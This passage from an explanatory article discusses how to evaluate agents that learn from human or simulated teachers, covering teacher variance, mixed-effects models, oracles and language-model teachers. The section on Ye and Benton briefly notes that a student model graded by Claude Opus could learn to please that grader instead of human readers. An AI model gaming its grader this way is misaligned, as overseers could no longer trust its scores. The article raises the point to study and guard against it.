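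This difference probably does not mean that the students who made suggestions knew more, since everyone had heard the solution beforehand. Participants had about half a second to respond at each step. A late judgement would apply to the wrong action, but a late suggestion was often still correct because the best action rarely changed between steps. If experts react faster than novices, researchers using such short steps could mistake speed for knowledge. Pausing the agent while the teacher responds would avoid this.

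The table gives a way to calculate each measure and a reason to interpret it carefully.

| Measure | Calculation | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of comments that are correct, according to a known solution or judges who do not know the author | Late feedback can look wrong |
| Frequency | Comments divided by opportunities to comment | A simple count is lower when the agent finishes quickly |
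| Specificity | Whether the comment is a verdict, names the problem or gives an exact correction | A more specific comment can be wrong |
| Answer content | Share of the remaining steps that the comment gives away | A correction often contains part of the solution |
| Time spent | Time from the end of the attempt to the comment | Typing speed affects it |
| Uptake | How often the agent does what the comment asks, minus how often it does so without the comment | The agent may follow bad advice |

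The frequency of feedback is a poor measure of its quality by itself. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), the same people trained two agents and gave them statistically equal amounts of input, yet one agent trained faster and collected more reward. The balance of praise and criticism matters too. In the study by Bignold and colleagues, the students who judged actions approved of them 66% of the time on average, so approval from such a teacher gives the agent less information than criticism does.

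It also helps to record how general each comment is. Chen and colleagues distinguish feedback about a field as a whole from feedback about particular examples. "Never put cast iron in the dishwasher" is general, while "take this pan out" applies to one case. The specific comment may fix the current task faster, but the general one is more likely to help with other cast iron pans.

Uptake can show why two groups get different results. Suppose the agent follows 80% of experts' comments but only 45% of non-experts', and would have done what either group suggested 30% of the time without the comments. Subtracting that 30% gives an uptake of 50 percentage points for experts and 15 for non-experts, which suggests that non-experts' wording is a problem. If uptake is equal but experts' agents succeed more often, the experts are probably giving better advice.

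### Measuring what the agent learned

A study can measure an agent's success in three ways. Independent success is the share of tasks the agent completes from the start after the teacher has left, so it excludes tasks where a person talked the agent through every step. The number of turns needed shows how much work teaching takes. Success on new tasks shows whether the agent learned something general, such as washing any dirty dish before using it. Unless users would keep the agent's context, researchers should clear it before testing new tasks, so that feedback can affect the result only through the agent's memory or weights.

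Researchers have to count failed sessions when they compare how many turns experts and non-experts take. Suppose a non-expert solves five easy tasks in two turns each, while an expert solves the same five in two turns each and five hard ones in six. The expert averages four turns per solved task, so the non-expert looks faster despite solving half as many. It is fairer to compare the share of tasks each solves within two turns, within four turns and so on.

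### Why fifty sessions with one teacher are not enough

Suppose J teachers each run K sessions. The result of session k with teacher j is

Yⱼₖ = μ + hⱼ + eⱼₖ

where μ is the average over all possible teachers, hⱼ is how far this teacher's average lies from it, and eⱼₖ is the remaining variation between sessions. Let s_h and s_e be the standard deviations of h and e. The study's average contains J independent values of h and JK independent values of e. The variance of an average is the variance of a single value divided by the number of values, so

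Var(Ȳ) = s_h²/J + s_e²/(JK)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. In this example, s_h is 0.12, so teachers' success rates typically differ from the average by about 12 percentage points. The value of s_e is 0.5, which is roughly right for yes-or-no results when half of the sessions succeed. The table shows 50 sessions divided in different ways.

| Teachers | Sessions per teacher | Standard error | 95% margin |
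|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.139 | ±27 points |
| 5 | 10 | 0.089 | ±17 points |
| 10 | 5 | 0.080 | ±16 points |
| 50 | 1 | 0.073 | ±14 points |

A researcher who treated the 50 sessions as independent would calculate a standard error of √(0.25/50) = 0.071 in every case. With one teacher, the correct value is almost twice as large. Adding sessions with the same person barely reduces the error, which would still be 0.121 after 1,000 sessions. A study with one teacher also cannot estimate s_h, so the researcher could not detect the problem from the study's own data. If s_h is 18 points, the rough value inferred earlier from the robot experiment by Liang and colleagues, the standard error for 50 sessions would be 0.193 with one teacher and 0.091 with ten.

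Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a similar formula for tests of language models, with questions in place of teachers and repeated answers in place of sessions. Miller also shows that in one reading test, where many questions share a passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

Detecting a teacher-by-method interaction, such as the 15-point one in the invented example, takes many more teachers. Researchers calculate the interaction from four averages, one for each combination of teacher and method, and each average adds variance. With ten teachers per combination and five sessions each, the standard error of the interaction is 16 points, which is larger than the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold, the study would need about 150 teachers with 20 sessions each.

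If each teacher uses both methods, h cancels when researchers subtract one result from the other. About 40 teachers, with 20 sessions per method, would then be enough if the difference between the methods has a standard deviation of 5 points across teachers. These estimates ignore variation between tasks.

### Teachers and tasks are samples

The psychologist Herbert Clark described the same kind of mistake in 1973. Experiments on language often tested whether people reacted differently to two types of words. Researchers treated the participants as a sample from a larger population but analysed the words as if no others existed. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises Clark's objection that words have peculiarities just as people do. A few unusual words could create a difference that would disappear with other words of the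 same types. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that tests accounting for only participants or only words can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

A study with one teacher and many sessions has the same flaw, because it cannot show whether its results hold for other teachers. The problem also applies to tasks. *The generalizability crisis* argues more broadly that psychologists routinely account for differences between participants but rarely for differences between the stimuli, tasks or research sites to which they also want to generalise.

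### A regression model for teachers and tasks

A mixed-effects model accounts for both kinds of sampling. It combines fixed effects, which are the differences the study wants to estimate, with random effects for units that researchers sampled from a larger population. Because success is a yes-or-no result, a logistic model is suitable, as Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends for such data. For the live study, it could be

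log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁T + β₂M + β₃TM + A · (β₄ + β₅T + β₆M + β₇TM) + uⱼ + vᵢ

Here p is the probability that teacher j's agent succeeds on task i. T is 1 if the teacher knows the task, M is 1 if the teacher knows the model, and A is 1 for Method A and 0 for Method B. The coefficients β₁ to β₃ describe the effects of familiarity under Method B. β₅ to β₇ describe how those effects differ under Method A, which is the teacher-by-method interaction. The random effect uⱼ accounts for differences between teachers in the same group, and vᵢ accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks.

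This version still assumes that familiarity helps equally on every task, though cooking knowledge matters more for cast iron than for a mug. According to Barr and colleagues, a model needs a random slope, which is an extra random effect, whenever the same unit appears several times under each condition. Every task appears with all groups and both methods, so the model should let the effects of T, M and A vary by task. If each teacher uses both methods, the effect of A should also vary by teacher. Leaving out these slopes can greatly increase false positives. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that, in automatic short-answer scoring, simpler models could lead to overly optimistic conclusions.

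The analysis may also need a random effect for each combination of teacher and task, to allow for the uneven expertise that Daniels-Koch and Freedman modelled. Estimating it requires several sessions per combination. If feedback changes the agent's weights, the analysis may need a second random effect for the trained copy of the agent, because some copies turn out better than others by chance. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a plan to handle such differences by dividing 100 participants equally among ten sets of trained agents and including a random effect for the agents. When each teacher trains only one copy, no analysis can separate the teacher's skill from luck in training, so researchers should train several copies on each teacher's feedback.

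A model with many random effects may fail to produce an estimate, and researchers who simplify it after seeing the results can choose the version they like best. *Confirmation bias* (2025) specified beforehand when it would switch to a simpler model. The significance threshold should also be set beforehand. Bignold and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1146, which is the p-value of one of their comparisons, and cited their small number of participants as the main reason.

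The coefficients describe changes in log-odds, which can differ from changes in percentage points. Researchers should therefore convert the results into predicted success rates for each group and method, so they can calculate the familiarity bias directly.

### Learning during the study and the order of methods

Over ten teaching sessions, a non-expert learns about the agent, and the agent changes too. Boukhelifa and colleagues cite this mutual adaptation as one reason interactive systems are hard to evaluate. Bignold and colleagues gave each participant only one episode, partly to keep people from becoming too familiar with the task. But if target users would teach an agent for months, their first session is a poor guide to what they will achieve.

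Researchers can instead record the session number and add it to the regression, along with its interaction with familiarity. The results may show, for example, that non-experts start 20 points behind and catch up after eight sessions, which is more useful to know than the average gap. Some later sessions should use the original version of the agent, so that researchers can separate teachers' learning from improvements in the agent. Liang and colleagues checked for drift this way.

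When the same teachers use two methods, practice also affects the comparison. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), people first taught a robot without signals showing what it had learned, then taught it with them. The researchers compared each person with themselves because teaching ability can vary greatly, but everyone used the two methods in the same order. Any benefit from practice would therefore have made the signals look more useful than they were.

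If every teacher uses Method A first and Method B second, the study measures d + g, where d is B's real advantage and g is the gain from practice. Reversing the order for half the teachers gives d − g for them, and the average of the two results is d. This works only if practice helps equally in both orders. Answering Method B's questions may help a teacher write clearer comments for Method A afterwards, a benefit that teachers who start with Method A don't get. If the two orders give different results, the safest comparison uses only the first method each person taught with, although that leaves half the data.

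### Rating familiarity beforehand

Asking people how much they know is easy but unreliable, as *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* showed for knowledge of English. In Bignold and colleagues' study, all participants heard the same explanation of Mountain Car, but those who would later judge actions rated their understanding higher than those who would suggest actions (p = 0.054). After teaching, the difference had almost disappeared (p = 0.698). The researchers suggest that judging actions may have been easier to understand, so the ratings may partly have measured how easy the interface seemed.

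Short tests measure familiarity better. To test task familiarity, a study can ask participants to find and correct mistakes in a few recordings that the main study does not use. Similarly, 66 people in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) solved two puzzles before the main experiment, and the analysis used their scores to adjust for individual skill.

Researchers can measure model familiarity by asking participants to predict what the agent will do. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* includes a suitable measure, the person's estimate of what the robot understands minus the robot's actual performance. If someone expects the agent to succeed on 90% of cleaning tasks and it succeeds on 60%, the difference is +0.3. Researchers should average the absolute values of these differences, because otherwise a person who overestimates one skill and underestimates another could appear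 perfectly informed. They can also separately ask participants which of two comments the agent is more likely to follow.

Researchers can best check participants' familiarity with the study at the end, because earlier questions could reveal the hypothesis. They can ask participants what they thought the study was testing and which method they believed was new. With two methods, about half of the guesses should be right by chance, so a much higher share would show that the blinding failed.

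### What a paper should report

- The target users, and how the teachers differ from them.
- The number of teachers, how the researchers found them and whether any were authors.
- Each group's scores for task and model familiarity, and what its members knew about the study.
- The instructions and practice that teachers received, and the order in which they used the methods.
- How teachers were assigned to methods, and whether teachers and judges knew which method was in use.
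- The number of sessions per teacher, including any that the researchers restarted or excluded.
- Success for each group with each method, with a margin of error that accounts for differences between teachers and tasks.
- The retry baseline and the results of the leakage audit.
- The comments and the agent's saved states, so that other researchers can replay them.

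## Do simulated teachers remove the problem?

Detecting a teacher-by-method interaction with about 150 human teachers would be expensive, and simulated teachers cost much less. A program needs no payment or ethics approval and can teach with every method in exactly the same way. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers can also reset a program after each experiment. A person who has taught with one method brings that experience to the next.

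According to Bignold and colleagues, a simulated teacher requires an existing solution or other information about the task, so it suits known problems and not new ones. If researchers give it the complete solution, it flags every mistake and never mislabels a correct action. It also works without fatigue and gives feedback in a form the learning algorithm can use. Such a program is an extreme version of an expert teacher. Replacing an author with it prevents the teacher from trying harder with a favoured method, but can increase familiarity bias, because target users may differ even more from the program than from the author.

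### Oracles in robot learning

A simulated teacher that knows the correct behaviour is often called an oracle. In *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) reviewed 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback. Thirteen came from recent robotics conferences, and the other five introduced influential algorithms such as TAMER and COACH. Of the 18, three used only oracles, five used only people and ten used both.

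Every oracle relied on known correct answers or a fully trained agent, and most gave immediate, flawless feedback. One paper added a second oracle that was wrong 32.7% of the time, to represent a non-expert. Eleven of the 18 papers acknowledged that people give feedback differently from oracles, but each discussed only one or two differences.

Huang and colleagues combined these differences into a model with five parts, for feedback that only approves or criticises. Delay is the time from the start of the agent's latest action to the teacher's response. The other four parts have these formulas, where an action's rank runs from 0 for the worst possible action to 1 for the best:

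frequency = actions that receive feedback / all actions

accuracy = actions that receive correct feedback / all actions

bias = ½ + ½ · (share of actions approved − share of actions that were optimal)

strictness = ½ · [average rank of approved actions + average of (1 − rank) for criticised actions]

To see how each part affects learning, the researchers trained a simulated taxi to pick up and drop off a passenger. They started with a perfect oracle and changed one part at a time, with five training runs per setting. They then measured the same five parts in 22 people, who spent 20 minutes judging a robot arm as it tried to lower a cup over a small ball.

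| Part | Perfect oracle | Effect of changing it in the taxi simulation | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Responds to every action | Less feedback slowed learning | About half did not respond to every action |
| Delay | None | Longer delays slowed learning | Everyone took some time |
| Strictness | Approves only the best action | A lenient teacher did great harm, and the most lenient prevented learning | Most scored between 50% and 70% |
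| Bias | Balanced | Little effect unless the teacher never criticised | About 90% had a slight positive bias |
| Accuracy | Always correct | Lower accuracy slowed learning | Less accurate than the oracle |

A method that works with a perfect oracle may fail with a teacher who approves of any reasonable action. People often do this because they recognise several ways to complete a task, or because they want to be kind to the robot.

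The accuracy formula counts silence as an error, so a person who comments on half of the actions and is always right scores only 50%. The strictness formula can give very different teachers the same score. Suppose an agent tries five actions equally often, with ranks of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A strict teacher who approves only the best action scores ½ × (1 + 0.625), or about 81%. A lenient teacher who criticises only the worst action also scores about 81%, from ½ × (0.625 + 1), while someone who answers at random scores about 50%. The participants' low scores could therefore reflect mistakes as well as leniency. The ambiguity in the strictness score does not affect the taxi simulation, where the researchers directly controlled which actions the oracle accepted.

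Researchers can't simply ask people for these values either. Participants adjusted sliders until an oracle seemed to give feedback as they did. Their settings for bias matched their actual behaviour fairly well (ρ = 0.634, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order), but their settings for delay, strictness and accuracy showed no significant relationship to it. Eight of the 22 participants believed they were at least 99% accurate.

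The model also leaves out changes in how a teacher gives feedback over time. One participant tolerated wrong attempts at first, to let the robot explore, and became stricter once it could catch the ball. An oracle with fixed settings would not reproduce this shift, even if those settings matched the participant's average behaviour.

### How realistic is a "realistic" teacher?

Some researchers have built measurements of people into their simulations. In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021) compared an agent that stores a teacher's advice and reuses it in similar situations with one that forgets advice after one use. They tested both agents with three kinds of simulated teacher.

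| Simulated teacher | How often it gives advice | How often the advice is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% |
| Realistic | 47.316% | 94.87% |
| Pessimistic | 23.658% | 47.435% |

On a cart-pole balancing task, the agent with a memory learned about 100 episodes sooner with the realistic teacher. With the optimistic teacher, the memory made no difference, because the teacher chose every action and the agent never needed to recall old advice. Researchers who tested only a perfect oracle would have concluded that the memory was useless, so here an extreme expert hides the method's benefit instead of inflating it.

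Both agents did worse with the pessimistic teacher than an agent without any advice. Nguyen and colleagues obtained this teacher's values by halving the realistic ones, not by observing poor teachers. Its advice was correct 47% of the time, which is slightly worse than a coin toss because the cart can only move left or right. The result shows the effect of nearly random advice, but it is weak evidence about non-experts.

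The realistic values come from earlier work, including the Mountain Car study with twenty students. Those students had heard the solution before they taught, so the values may be too high for newcomers. The values also may not apply to pole balancing, which a person might find harder to judge. The definition of accuracy also differs from the one used by Huang and colleagues. If silence counted as an error, the realistic teacher's accuracy would be about 45% instead of 95%.

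### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Bignold and colleagues tested 36 simulated teachers in Mountain Car rather than trying to find one realistic teacher. They varied accuracy and availability (how often the teacher can respond) from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Each teacher trained 100 agents. If a person spent ten minutes on each of these 3,600 training runs, the experiment would require 600 hours of teaching.

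The teachers approved when the car accelerated in the direction it was already moving, which builds the momentum it needs to climb the hill. Even a little mostly correct feedback helped considerably, but performance quickly got worse as the feedback became less accurate. The inaccurate teachers made their mistakes at random, though, unlike people, who often make mistakes for a reason.

A hypothetical newcomer might think the car should always accelerate to the right, towards the goal. This teacher is correct only when the car is moving right. If the car spends half its time moving each way, the teacher's accuracy is 50%.

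In the experiment by Bignold and colleagues, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. Approval adds 1 point and criticism subtracts 1. If a teacher is wrong at random half of the time, approval and criticism cancel out on average, so the agent can still learn from the task's own penalty. The newcomer approves of accelerating right, so an agent that always does this gets −1 + 1 = 0 points per step but never reaches the goal. To reach it, the agent must sometimes accelerate left, which the newcomer criticizes, and it loses 2 points on each of those steps. The agent therefore scores higher if it never reaches the goal.

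Both teachers are equally accurate, but only the newcomer's feedback would lead the agent to fail. Bignold and colleagues propose ways to simulate some systematic differences between teachers, such as limiting a teacher's knowledge to part of the task or using a partly trained agent as the teacher. Researchers would still need to find out which false beliefs real newcomers hold.

Assumptions about mistakes can also affect comparisons between forms of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* simulated six forms, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and descriptions of groups of similar situations. Descriptions were generally among the most successful and held up well under added noise. But the program calculated each description from the true reward, which no person can see. It also discarded any correction that failed to improve on the original behaviour, so the simulated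 teacher's corrections always helped until the researchers added noise.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* used comparable amounts of noise for every form of feedback. If people compare two attempts more reliably than they describe what makes a situation good, comparisons could do better in practice than in simulation. The paper recommends fitting the noise to measurements from human experiments.

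### Language models as teachers

A language model can write comments, so it resembles a human teacher more closely than a program that only approves or criticises. In *InterFeedback*, Zhao, Pei and colleagues (2025) used three commercial models to simulate people helping another model with questions about images. Ten smaller models served as students, each with one chance to correct a wrong answer.

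For each pair, the test included only questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not. This prevented teachers from confidently explaining questions they couldn't solve, but it also excluded a common situation for non-experts. Every simulated teacher knew the task well enough to find the correct answer.

The table shows results on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. The averages give equal weight to the ten students.

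| Teacher | Errors corrected after a detailed comment | Errors corrected after "right or wrong" only | Students who did better with detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 33.6% | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.3% | 26.6% | 5 of 10, with one tie |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 27.4% | 5 of 10 |

Detailed comments clearly helped only when GPT-4o wrote them. A study with one simulated teacher could therefore reach a conclusion about detailed feedback that does not hold for another simulated teacher, even though both can solve all the questions.

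Each pair of models had a different set of questions, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4o was the best teacher. Right-or-wrong feedback should work equally well whoever gives it, yet one student, Qwen2-VL-7B, corrected 72.2% of its errors after such feedback on the questions used with GPT-4o and 44.9% on those used with Gemini. Most of the apparent difference between these teachers may therefore come from the questions. One published entry for Claude also lists more test questions than the student got wrong, so the Claude averages may contain an error.

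Zhao and colleagues also had a person teach four leading models of the time on 120 tasks. They used only one trained user, who fully understood all the questions, because people with different backgrounds and expertise might give different feedback. Using one teacher made the comparison between models more consistent but removed the variation between teachers needed to study familiarity. The user's third and final message included the correct answer, so models that succeeded at that stage had already been given it.

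### A model in place of the expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used Claude Opus, a large commercial model, in place of a human expert. They studied how a small amount of expert feedback could improve work that software cannot easily check. One student model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and a stronger one, Claude Haiku 4.5, planned experiments for AI safety research.

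A copy of the student model graded the student's attempts, and the student trained to get high scores from it. The expert commented on fewer attempts, and the researchers used those comments to improve the grader by changing its prompt or training its weights.

They measured success as the share of a possible gain that each method recovered:

share recovered = (score with the method − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

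The best score came from training the student directly on the expert's own scores.

| Grader | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no expert comments | 8% | 39% |
| Prompt based on expert comments | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Weights trained on expert comments | About 80% to 100% | 100% |

For the stronger student, putting the expert's feedback into the grader's prompt worked no better than the basic prompt, but training the grader's weights on the same feedback helped a lot. Researchers who tried only prompts might have concluded that a capable model has nothing to learn from an expert.

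Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit guidance on grading. However, the two students also did different tasks, and each method had only one or two training runs, so the difference may not come from the students' ability.

The expert model also evaluated the final results, so a student that learned to write stories to Claude Opus's taste would get a high score whether or not human readers liked them. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model simplifies a human expert's preferences. A model can also work far longer than a person. Even the lighter version of weight training for Haiku 4.5 began with 3,000 evaluated plans. At ten minutes per plan, a human expert would need 500 hours and might become less careful over that time.

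### What to simulate and what to ask people

Simulation works well for measuring the effect of one known difference between teachers. For example, in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) studied how often a teacher should correct a robot arm. Their program sent the arm a command to undo a movement that had taken its hand away from the target. They tested eleven frequencies, from no feedback to feedback on 99% of movements, with 20 agents for each frequency on each of five versions of the task. No single frequency was best, and the results suggest changing the frequency as the agent improves. A person could not keep to an exact frequency through so many trials, or be sure of changing nothing else.

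Simulation can also show how good feedback has to be for one method to beat another. Suppose Method A does better than Method B when more than 80% of the teacher's comments are correct. Researchers can find this threshold with a simulated teacher, but they need to study target users to learn whether those users reach it, what their incorrect comments have in common, whether they notice a mistake, and when they give up.

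A language model told to act like a beginner does not solve this problem by itself. It may make the mistakes attributed to beginners in its training data or prompt, and researchers must observe some real beginners to know whether those mistakes are realistic.

Researchers can combine simulated teachers with human studies. If a few newcomers to Mountain Car keep telling the car to drive straight at the goal, researchers can program that belief into a simulated teacher and test every method against it. They should then test the same methods with new human teachers to check whether the simulation predicts how much each method helps and how the methods rank. Huang and colleagues took the first step by measuring how people's feedback differs from an oracle's, but they did not train agents on that feedback or test whether the oracle, once adjusted for those differences, predicts how well people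 teach.
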